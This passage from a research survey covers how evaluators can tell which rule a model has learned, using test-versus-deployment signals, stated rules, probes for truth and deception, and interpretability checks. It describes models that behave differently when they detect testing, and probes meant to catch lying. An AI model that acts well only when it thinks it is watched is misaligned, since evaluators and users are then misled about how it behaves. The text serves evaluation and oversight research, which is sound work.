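If the model's observations carry no information about the regime, V is zero and the rival makes no difference to behaviour. If the only clue is a yes-or-no signal that identifies the regime correctly 60% of the time, I(Z; R) is about 0.02, and the probability of any kind of action can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the signal is right 90% of the time, the formula allows a difference of 86 points, which is a weak limit.

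Evaluators can look for such signals by training a classifier to tell test inputs from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the model under test might be able to do the same. Kaur found that prompts in two safety benchmarks were much more alike than real queries, which suggests that the classifier would often succeed. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may detect something the classifier missed.

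A small average difference can also hide a serious difference on rare inputs. Suppose that one real input in a thousand contains a clue that never appears in tests, and that real and test inputs are otherwise alike. The overall probability of any kind of action then differs by at most 0.1 percentage points between tests and real use, however the model behaves on inputs with the clue.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated robot that has to cross a bridge over lava. The test layouts always have guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One rule always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated test runs, the first rule failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. Santos-Grueiro also constructed a language model that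 behaved differently when given an explicit signal that it was being tested. This shows that a language model can follow such a rule, but not that ordinary training produces one.

In the lava example, if nearly all of the second rule's failures happened on layouts without guardrails, the rule failed on about 97% of those layouts, so testing it on one of them would probably have exposed it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because adding the layout changes E. But the evaluator has to know which signal to remove, and testing for a signal nobody has listed is as hard as testing for an unlisted rival concept.

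An evaluator doesn't need to identify the signal if they record real use and later choose a random sample to check. The model can't behave well only on the sampled responses, because it has no information about which ones will be chosen when it responds. If 3,000 sampled responses are all as intended, the usual limit of about 0.1% applies to the recorded period, even if the model can recognise every formal test. The method depends on a grader who can recognise bad responses, and it gives little evidence about later inputs that differ from the recorded ones. It also can't be used before release, because it checks responses that have already reached users.

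## The rule a model states as evidence

Checking a random sample of a model's responses puts an upper bound on how often it departs from the intended concept, but doesn't show what rule it follows. If the model can write, an evaluator can also ask it to state its rule. Suppose two classifiers have seen only lower-case, five-word strings without plurals and have labelled every one correctly. One says it answers yes if one of the words is 'lizard', and the other says it answers yes if the letters 'lizard' appear anywhere in the string. If both reports are accurate, the classifiers have learned different rules even though their labels so far are identical.

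As with a test score, the strength of a stated rule as evidence depends on how often each kind of model would state it. Suppose a model that uses the word rule states it 70% of the time. If a model that uses the letter rule states the word rule only 7% of the time, the statement multiplies the odds for the word rule by 10. But "contains the word 'lizard'" is also the obvious way to describe the examples. If that leads a model that uses the letter rule to state the word rule 60% of the time, the statement multiplies the odds by less than 1.2.

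A stated rule is faithful if it accurately describes what the model does. Sherburn and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it fits the model's answers on a wide range of new inputs, both ordinary and unusual. The rule must therefore account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. For example, suppose the task is to detect the word 'lizard', and a model states that rule but also answers yes to 'lizards'. The rule describes the task correctly but is not faithful, because it doesn't fit the model's answer to 'lizards'.

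An evaluator therefore has to test a stated rule on new items, like any other candidate, but the statement can give the evaluator a rule that nobody had listed. If the stated rule is to look for reptiles, for example, the evaluator knows to try 'gecko'. And if a model's statements have predicted its answers well on many earlier tasks, its next statement is evidence even before anyone tests it. Behavioural tests can't confirm a stated reason for the labels, though, because two models can give the same labels for different reasons, like the word-comparing and look-up programs.

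### ArticulateRules

Sherburn and colleagues created ArticulateRules, mostly in 2023, to measure how often language models can state the rules that fit their own answers. Its 29 rule functions are templates that become rules when someone fills in a word or number. They range from "contains the word W" to "starts with the word W or repeats the word W′ but not both". A program generates strings of five lower-case words or digits and labels each True or False. In one task, a model sees labelled strings and labels a new one. In the others, it sees similar examples and either writes the rule or picks it from two options.

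Ordinary lower-case strings could not settle details of the rules, such as whether 'DOG' counts as 'dog', so the researchers wrote 15 kinds of altered input. Some change a word slightly, for example by misspelling 'receive' as 'recieve' or splitting 'frog' into 'fro g'. Others translate a word, change its capitals, move it, or add Markdown formatting asterisks. One kind replaces the string with an instruction to label the input True, which the model should ignore.

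Five OpenAI models had to learn the rules from 64 examples in the prompt, half of them altered. The altered test strings always used a kind of change that those examples did not include. The results cover only the three rule functions on which each model classified ordinary strings best:

| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Picks the right rule from two | States the right rule |
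|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93.1% | 100% | 71.9% |
| GPT-3 | 99.0% | 89.8% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| Curie (smaller) | 93.8% | 76.1% | 43.8% | 1.0% |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 labelled the strings almost equally well, but GPT-4 stated the rule about ten times as often. A model's failure to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't follow the rule. The 72% is not an average over all 29 functions, and the two models' best three functions may have differed.

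A correct statement also doesn't show that GPT-4 was describing how it labels strings. The prompt contained the labelled examples, and the researchers found that 16 ordinary examples were enough for a person to work out any of the rules. GPT-4 could have inferred the rule from the examples too, without using any information about its own labelling. For this reason, Sherburn and colleagues call success on their test necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation of a model's internal process. It would be more revealing to test a model that breaks the rule in its examples, perhaps by labelling 'LIZARD' True even though the prompt labels it False. If that model reported that it ignores capitals, the examples alone could not explain the report.

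With examples in the prompt alone, GPT-3 labelled more than 90% of ordinary strings correctly for only 5 of the 29 functions. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it, kept ten functions that it had learned perfectly, and trained it further on altered strings. It then scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten. When they asked it to state the rule for 200 instances, it got none right. They would have accepted an unexpected rule that matched the model's answers, but they found none among the hundreds of statements they read.

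One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that fine-tuning had added a simple step that converts the network's internal activity into a label, and the model could not put this step into words. It may also have learned something slightly different from the intended rule. To see how it would handle unfamiliar changes, they trained other copies on every kind of alteration except one, and then tested them on that one. They did this for the three kinds that had most often fooled GPT-3:

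| Alteration withheld from training | Rules with over 90% accuracy on it, out of 10 | Accuracy for "contains the word W" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to label the string True | 10 | 100% |
| Spaces inserted into words | 6 | 100% |
| Markdown styling | 3 | 70% |

A copy that had never trained on Markdown broke the rule "contains the word W" on 30% of the Markdown strings, so the textbook statement of the rule would not have been fully faithful to that copy's behavior. The main fine-tuned model had trained on Markdown, but it might still break the rule on some sixteenth kind of alteration. Its test was also small, with about 30 items per rule, so even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

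### Intended and unintended rules in ConceptARC

A program can check the labels in ArticulateRules, but many concepts need human judgment. Beger and colleagues judged the stated rules by hand in their ConceptARC study. They used 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts and tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which have since been superseded. In the text version of the puzzles, each colour is written as a digit from 0 to 9.

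The puzzles' designers had supplied the intended rules, so the judges did not have to decide what each concept was. They sorted the stated rules into three classes. Here are four rules for one puzzle, in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects:

| Solver | Stated rule, paraphrased | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove only the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
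| Claude | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour code, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

A correct-unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but misses the intended concept. Gemini's rule depends on the order of the colour codes, which the designers had assigned arbitrarily. It gave the wrong grid for this puzzle's test input, but other unintended rules gave the right one.

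In a puzzle about stacked shapes, for example, Claude had to find the shape at the bottom. It looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. The other shapes usually hide parts of the bottom one, so its density tends to be low. Claude's rule works on the demonstrations and all the test grids, but it would fail on a similar stack where a shape higher up was sparser.

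For answers that were correct, with the puzzles in text for the models and in images for people, the classes were:

| Solver | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Adding the unintended and incorrect rules together gives about 27% for o3 and Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

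From the classes for o3's wrong answers, we can calculate how often the test grids exposed unintended rules. Over all 480 puzzles, o3 stated a correct-unintended rule about 29% of the time, and 55% of those answers were still right, compared with 96% when it stated the intended rule. A single test grid therefore caught fewer than half of the unintended rules.

When the models worked from images, their stated rules were better evidence of what they had recognised than their answers were. o3 stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time and produced the right grid 29.2% of the time, a gap of 10.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 15.5). Gemini's gap was wider (23.5% and 5.8%). The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, and the researchers found apparent errors of this kind in about half of o3's answers. If a model states the right rule but misreads the picture,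 a wrong grid is poor evidence that it missed the concept.

### How far to trust the ConceptARC rules

Beger and colleagues checked faithfulness by comparing each rule with the grid the model gave with it. The two agreed in more than 90% of cases for every model, including 98.1% for o3 with text. This check rules out many careless or invented explanations, but it can't separate rules that produce the same grid. In the puzzle about the colour in the middle, for example, Claude's rule about the second smallest of the rarest colour codes gives the same grid as the intended rule. A stricter check would use separate queries to give the model more grids on which the two rules differ, and see which rule predicts its answers.

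Classifying the rules required judgment. One member of the team classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the whole team discussed doubtful cases. To measure reliability, four people independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules, and the average kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.70. This agreement is high enough to support a conclusion that groups differ greatly, but not high enough to rely on the class of every individual rule.

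The comparison with people is less certain. The human rules came from an earlier study that collected them only for correct answers, and the team could not classify 18.8% of them. If all of these missed the intended concept, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, almost as high as o3's. If they are left out, the human figure is about 9%. The lower figures are more plausible, since a vague or missing rule isn't necessarily wrong, but a much smaller gap between people and o3 is still possible.

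People also saw coloured grids instead of digits, so they couldn't use the order of the colour codes. They might have taken some of the same shortcuts if they had been given text. Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested this. Their point is that others had taken high scores on this same text encoding as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and the stated rules undermine that inference. This is a good answer about how to interpret the scores, but it doesn't show that people would do better than the models under the same conditions.

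Rules also changed when the researchers repeated a puzzle. They ran each model three times on 48 test grids, with text and without tools. The overall share of each class was stable, but the rule for a given grid fell into the same class in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time. Any two runs agreed on 66% to 71% of grids. Inconsistent judging could explain some of this variation, but probably not all of it, since two people classifying the same rule agreed more often. Beger and colleagues therefore present their results as patterns across many answers, not as fixed strategies for particular puzzles. An evaluator who wants to know how a model handles one puzzle should ask for the rule several times.

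The researchers did not classify newer models' rules. They argue that the distinction between a high score and the intended ability applies to any model, which is true but doesn't show how often newer ones use unintended rules. They also ran a small test on GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, using two public sets of similar puzzles. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which should make no difference to a solver that ignores the order of the codes. Accuracy on the easier set fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The researchers suspect that training fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. The model might have used numerical shortcuts or had more trouble reading unfamiliar symbols, and its stated rules could help tell these explanations apart.

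### Inferring a rule from the labels

Even if a model can't state its rule, another model may be able to work it out. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use this idea to measure which concepts language models can convey to one another in words. Their method has four steps:

1. A model called the transmitter gets a prompt that describes a concept, such as "does this joke end with a surprise?", and labels a set of texts yes or no.
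2. A second model, the receiver, sees the texts and labels but not the prompt. It writes a prompt that would have produced those labels.
3. The transmitter labels new texts twice, once with the original prompt and once with the receiver's.
4. The researchers calculate the mutual information between the two sets of labels, which is the number of bits that one set reveals about the other.

The researchers compare labels because a receiver can write words that sound like the original prompt without being able to apply the rule. Mutual information gives the maximum score even to a prompt that reverses every label, so they also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the yes and no items.

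A ceiling and a floor help interpret the scores. The ceiling comes from planted rules that a program can check, such as "contains at least one question mark". The floor comes from receivers that see shuffled labels or no examples. For concepts with human labels, prompts with higher recovery scores tended to produce more accurate labels, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.68.

High recovery shows that the transmitter applied some rule that the receiver could put into words, but not that this was the rule in the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for stories with a coherent invented world, but the transmitter says yes to any story longer than the median. If the receiver notices the pattern and writes a prompt about length, its prompt and the original will produce the same labels on new stories, and recovery will be high. Spangher and colleagues give this length rule as an example of what their measure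 can't exclude. The planted rules show that the method can recover a known rule, but not that the transmitter followed its prompt in other cases.

An evaluator who reads the receiver's prompt would at least see that it mentions length. But if the receiver guesses that the concept is "rich worldbuilding", the transmitter might respond to that prompt by choosing long stories as well. The labels would match and the wording would look right, even though the transmitter never assessed the invented worlds. A consistent misreading can go unnoticed because the same model applies both prompts. Having a different model or a person apply the receiver's prompt is a partial safeguard. When Spangher and colleagues had the receiver apply the prompt, recovery over 55 concepts fell from 0.052 to 0.040 bits.

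Another problem is that near-equivalent concepts violate the method's assumption that the chance of a wrong rule fitting all the examples falls quickly as their number grows. If two rules disagree on 1% of texts, 30 random examples have a 74% chance of fitting both. A receiver that picks the wrong rule will still score about 0.92 bits out of a possible 1, if yes and no are equally common and the disagreements go both ways equally often. To tell the rules apart, the evaluator has to include texts on which they disagree, both among the receiver's examples and in the final comparison.

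Low recovery is also ambiguous. Spangher and colleagues studied 1,270 concepts, mostly about writing quality and other qualitative judgments, using 14 models with up to 73 billion parameters. Recovery reached the level of the planted rules for 321 concepts and was still rising with model capability for 884. For the other 65, it levelled off below that level. Many of those 65 depended on identity or on knowledge of a social group. The transmitters labelled them as consistently as the other concepts, so the transmitters may have followed a stable rule that the receivers could not express. The boundaries between the three groups are uncertain. When the researchers resampled the data, 163 concepts had less than a 60% chance of staying in the same group.

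The method is still useful for finding candidate rules. An evaluator can show a receiver the labels from the model under test, ask for several rules that would explain them, and write items that those rules would label differently. The model under test doesn't need to explain itself or even produce text.

### Training models to explain themselves

Sherburn and colleagues tried to improve the fine-tuned GPT-3 by training it on 500 correct statements of rules. They left ten functions out of this training. The model stated the rule correctly in 40%, 15% and 5% of cases for three of them, and never for the other seven. It often named the right word but stated the wrong rule. For example, when the rule was "contains the word 'broke'", it wrote that 'broke' was in position 4 and not capitalised.

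More recent work trains models on records of what they actually do. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this for three tasks: judging the sentiment of short posts, deciding how two sentences are logically related, and sorting news by topic. For each input x with predicted label y, they measured the influence of a word w as

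I(w | x) = p(y | x) − p(y | x with w blanked out)

The researchers treated the most influential word as the correct explanation. The models learned to give it in one of three styles: naming the word, blanking it out, or changing one word to reverse the label. To test each explanation, the researchers edited the input to match it and checked in a new session whether the model's label changed.

The experiments used two sizes of Tulu-2, an older model based on Meta's Llama 2. Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on sentiment, the share of explanations that passed rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when the model named a word, from 11.0% to 20.4% when it blanked one out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it changed one.

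The first two results look poor partly because many posts have several words that support the same label, so removing one doesn't change it. In a sample of the training posts, blanking out the most influential word changed the larger model's label only 30.4% of the time, so 25.5% is fairly close to the highest score such explanations could achieve.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks and explanation styles. Training the larger model to name important words in the sentiment task also improved its explanations by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. The other two styles did not transfer reliably to new tasks, but training in one style often helped with another.

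One-word explanations, even faithful ones, reveal little about which of two near-equivalent rules a model uses. In the string "river shoe lizard cloud pear", blanking out "lizard" changes the label under both the word rule and the letter rule. Doi and colleagues also tested the models with longer explanations, but these too pointed to words in a particular input and didn't state a general rule.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the effect of a change to the input. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". They then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and what it became. Without training on these records, Qwen predicted both correctly 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had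 selected questions so that about half of the answers changed. After training, Qwen was right on 83.4% of new questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model trained on the same records, reached 58.1%.

Li and colleagues take this gap as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler explanation is that a copy of Qwen can answer the question without the hint, and its answer will usually match the original's. It could do this without any access to the process behind its answer. Either explanation would be good enough for an evaluator who wants to predict behaviour. But the trained copy was describing the original, unchanged Qwen, so the result doesn't show that the copy could describe its own behaviour after training. The researchers warn that people should check such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

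The training records also limit which rules a model can learn to distinguish in its explanations. Suppose a classifier matches letters, but its developer trains it to report that it looks for the word 'lizard', because that is the intended rule. The classifier can learn to give this report without changing how it labels strings. A classifier that uses the word rule would give the same report after the same training, so the report would no longer help an evaluator decide between them. Training on the classifier's own answers avoids this only if the records include strings that the two rules label differently, such as "river shoe lizards cloud pear". With ordinary lower-case strings alone, both reports fit every record, so the training can reward the false report as much as the true one.

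## The inside of the model as evidence

Besides asking a model for its rule, researchers with access to the network can read its activations, the numbers it computes between input and label. They have to work out what the activations represent by comparing them with labelled inputs, so two concepts that agree on those inputs fit the activations equally well.

### Probes for truth

A probe is a small classifier whose only input is a model's activations. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how to build one for truth. Researchers give a language model statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", record the activations near the end of each statement, and train the probe to output 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. They use activations near the end because information in these models flows only from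 earlier words to later ones, so activations at earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a published probe of this kind for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. After being trained on other subjects, the probe was 82% accurate on scientific facts. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the "not" would have scored about 18%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 57%. They conclude that the probe had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

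A probe meant to detect truth could instead detect whether a statement is widely believed. Nearly everyone who has heard of Tripoli believes it is in Libya, so "true" and "widely believed" give almost the same labels on statements like this. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs popular misconceptions and little-known truths, labelled by people who don't share the misconceptions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a probe can capture the labellers' choices instead of what the model represents. It adds that a two-way probe has to label even contested claims and statements about unfamiliar things "true" or "false".

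Negation no longer causes probes much difficulty, at least for simple statements. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a probe trained on statements about cities, Spanish translations, and the negations of both. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, was 1.0 among affirmative statements and also among negated ones.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a truth probe and a probe for the false beliefs of a past era use directions in the activations that are almost at right angles. The truth probe therefore does not just detect what people of that era believed, though the paper allows that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts in models by fine-tuning, and linear probes could not tell the most plausible ones from genuine knowledge,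 so such a probe shows at best what the model treats as true.

### Tests that separate truth from its rivals

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave eight earlier probes the equivalent of cue-conflict items. They built three sets of prompts in which the true answer goes against a rival concept:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt includes examples that reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
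- **Persona belief.** The prompt assigns the model a character with a false belief ("Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13") but doesn't tell it to express the belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", obeys it.

In a fourth test, the model plays a character such as a flat-earther, and the probe has to rank true answers above the character's false ones. These are results for Llama 3.3 70B, with 0.5 as chance:

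| What the probe learned from | Role-play | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, with negations | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| New probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.105 means the probe ranked the false answer that followed the instruction above the true answer that didn't about 90% of the time. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. The new probe was trained on the same kinds of statement as the probe in the first row, plus questions that the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. Those extra examples separate truth from compliance and likelihood.

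Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data around these rivals, so, as they point out, the perfect scores are unsurprising. The role-play score is better evidence. On another model, Gemma 4, however, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three rival tests but scored only 0.171 on role-play, presumably because of a rival that nobody has listed.

Deception is harder to probe for than truth. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false, so a probe for falsehood can miss them. It can also be unclear whether an output should be labelled deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares the problem to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may intend its owner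 to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. A researcher has to determine which is true before labelling the whine as strategic deception, and the same applies to a model's output.

How researchers obtain their examples also matters. *Did you lie?*, a 2026 post about 13 models trained to lie, reports that detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

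### Right answers from wrong digits

Some networks, called concept-based models, first convert their input into named concepts, such as the digits in a picture, and then compute the label from those concepts. Users can read the concepts, which seem to show the basis for each label. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is misleading.

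In one of the tasks, the model sees two handwritten digits and says whether their sum is odd. Suppose it swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on, so that it reads 3 + 4 as 2 + 5. Each swap turns an even digit odd or an odd digit even, but swapping both digits doesn't change whether the sum is odd. The model therefore labels every sum correctly while misreading every digit.

The model gets the labels right whenever it preserves the parity of all ten digits or reverses it for all ten. There are 2 × 5^10 such ways to read the digits, about 19.5 million, and only one is correct. In Bortolotti and colleagues' example, the model reads each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1. They call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the model gets the right labels from concepts other than the intended ones.

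A model has even more possible shortcuts when it also has to learn how to combine the concepts. In a version of the task with only the smallest digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts if the model is given the rule for combining the concepts and about 100,000 if it has to learn the rule.

They also prove that training can identify the intended concepts under these conditions:

1. Each input determines its true concepts, and those determine its label.
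2. The model never becomes more confident in a label by dividing its probability between two sets of concepts that lead to different labels.
3. No shortcut that assigns definite concepts and labels fits all the training data.

Under these conditions, every model that fits the training data as well as possible has learned the intended concepts. The concepts may have different names or a different order in the model, but its combining rule corrects for this.

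Predicting the sum itself meets the third condition. If the model knows how to add and reads both digits in the same way, the pair 3 and 3 has to give 6, so it must read a 3 as 3. The same argument fixes every other digit. Experiments agree with the theory. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses:

| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: digits | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: digits |
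|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, given the rule | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| DeepProbLog variant, learns the rule | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Concept bottleneck model, learns the rule | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, learns the rule | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained a concept bottleneck model on a version of the data that left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The model could then get the training pairs right by reading only parity and subtracting the second value from the first, which gives the wrong answer on the missing pairs. Its F1 was 0.99 on the kinds of pair included in training and 0.01 on the missing kind.

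Giving the model the correct digits during training raised the score on missing pairs to only 0.40, because the model could still combine the digits wrongly. Also training the combining rule directly raised the score to 0.97. Common remedies that need no extra labels, such as requiring the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, did not improve how well it identified the digits.

### An audit of bird classifiers

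The standard visual test for concept-based models is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The concepts are attributes such as "has a curved beak". In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary classifiers to identify the species using only the attributes that people had marked for each photograph. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept-based models is 70% or more.

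The 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. One worker labelled each photograph, with some errors, and a model can detect how curved a beak is, while the worker could only answer yes or no. But the gap is large enough that it's worth asking where the extra accuracy comes from.

The training labels partly explain this. Most researchers replace each photograph's attribute labels with the majority vote for its species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels, even for attributes that aren't visible in it. These majority-vote labels match the photograph's own labels only about 82% of the time. A model that recognises the species can predict all the majority-vote labels correctly without detecting any of the attributes.

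**Leakage and bypass.** The auditors trained a simple classifier to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone. If it does worse than the model, the model may be using information that bypasses the scores. They tested a concept bottleneck model (CBM) and a concept embedding model (CEM), which also keeps a list of numbers for each concept:

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | From its concept scores | From scores rounded to yes or no |
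|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, photograph labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, photograph labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| CBM, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

With photograph labels, the CEM lost 15 points when the classifier had only its concept scores. A classifier given the CEM's longer lists reached 68.6%, so those lists contained the missing information. The CBM's gaps are small, and differences in training could explain part of them.

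Even when little information bypasses the concept scores, the scores may not represent the attributes, because a score for "curved beak" can itself carry information about the species. To measure this, the auditors restricted how much of the picture each part of a network could see. Species accuracy from the concept scores fell from 72% with a standard network to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17 pixels and 16% with 9. Some of this drop would be expected even if the scores represented only the attributes, because the smallest patches are too small to show many of them. With 33-pixel patches, training the network on species as well as attributes raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered attribute accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

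**Localisation and occlusion.** Restricting the network to small patches didn't ensure that its score for an attribute peaked near the correct part. With species labels, the score did so for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. The head identifies the species well, so the network used it in place of other parts. With photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

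The auditors then blurred the relevant part of the bird. In the patch-based network, the concept score fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 when they blurred a random area. In the CEM, it fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.017 for a random area, but blurring the part changed the species prediction in 19.4% of cases. Saralajew and colleagues compare each model only with its own control, because the scales and test cases differ. Even that comparison counts against the CEM, because its species predictions depended on something in the blurred areas that hardly affected its concept scores.

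### Descriptions of single neurons

Most networks have no built-in concepts, so researchers try to describe their basic units, called neurons, afterwards. They might say that a neuron responds to pets, then check this by comparing its activity over many inputs with labels for "pet". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ask whether the scores for such comparisons can distinguish the right concept from one that is too narrow or too broad.

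Suppose six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active only for the first three. Recall is the share of active inputs that fit the description. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the inputs that do both by those that do either:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
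|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the description "animal" has the same recall as "pet", and "dog" has the same precision. In a common check, people look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits. This measures only recall. If a neuron responds only to the word "lizard", the description "contains the letters 'lizard'" also gets perfect recall. Strings with "lizards" would expose the error, but people don't see them in this check because these strings don't activate the neuron.

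The researchers turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept and removes half of its positive labels at random. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. They required a drop of more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, in experiments on real networks and in simulations.

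Five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall). Recall and AUC failed the extra-labels test, precision failed the missing-labels test, and plain accuracy failed both. But correlation failed when half the sample came from the neuron's most active inputs. Sampling this way is common because it saves effort, but it makes correlation behave more like recall.

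Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a concept applies to one input in 1,000 and a neuron matches it perfectly. Doubling the number of inputs labeled positive lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, because nearly all inputs are still correct negatives, but it lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

Oikarinen and colleagues call these tests necessary but not sufficient. The tests halve or double the labels, a much larger change than swapping one concept for a near-equivalent. If a rival concept covers everything the correct one does plus 1% more, its F1 is still 0.995, and noise in the neuron or the labels can easily hide the difference.

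Methods that search for concepts automatically also give ambiguous results. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that the same method can extract very different concepts from the same activations when only the random seed changes. It proves that a unique answer requires restrictions on the candidate explanations. For example, a feature that is on half the time could reflect a concept that is present half the time and always turns it on, or equally one that is present three-quarters of the time and turns it on in two-thirds of those cases.

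Even a whole rule built from activations may not be specific to the model. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted simple rules to 16 yes-or-no readings from inside text classifiers. The rules reproduced 88.8% of the classifiers' decisions on average. Rules that used the same readings, but with weights refitted to the correct labels, reproduced 88.7%. On the 281 items that a classifier got wrong, which are the most informative, the original rules matched 66.2% of its decisions and the refitted ones 63.7%, a difference of about seven items. The overall score is therefore very weak evidence of whether a rule describes the classifier or just the task.

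### What intervening adds

A probe may find information that the network never uses. For example, a text classifier's activations might encode where 'lizard' appears in a string even if the position has no effect on the label. Researchers test whether the network uses an internal quantity by changing it and observing the effect on the output.

An interchange intervention copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain units record whether the third word is "lizard". They run the network on "river shoe lizard cloud pear" and copy those units' activations into a run on "river shoe stone cloud pear". If the hypothesis is right, the label from the second run should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true over many pairs of inputs.

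This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but several mechanisms may still pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

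The network had two hidden layers of three units. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to the network's units with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Starting from the network instead, they found 85 parts that computed XOR by themselves, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

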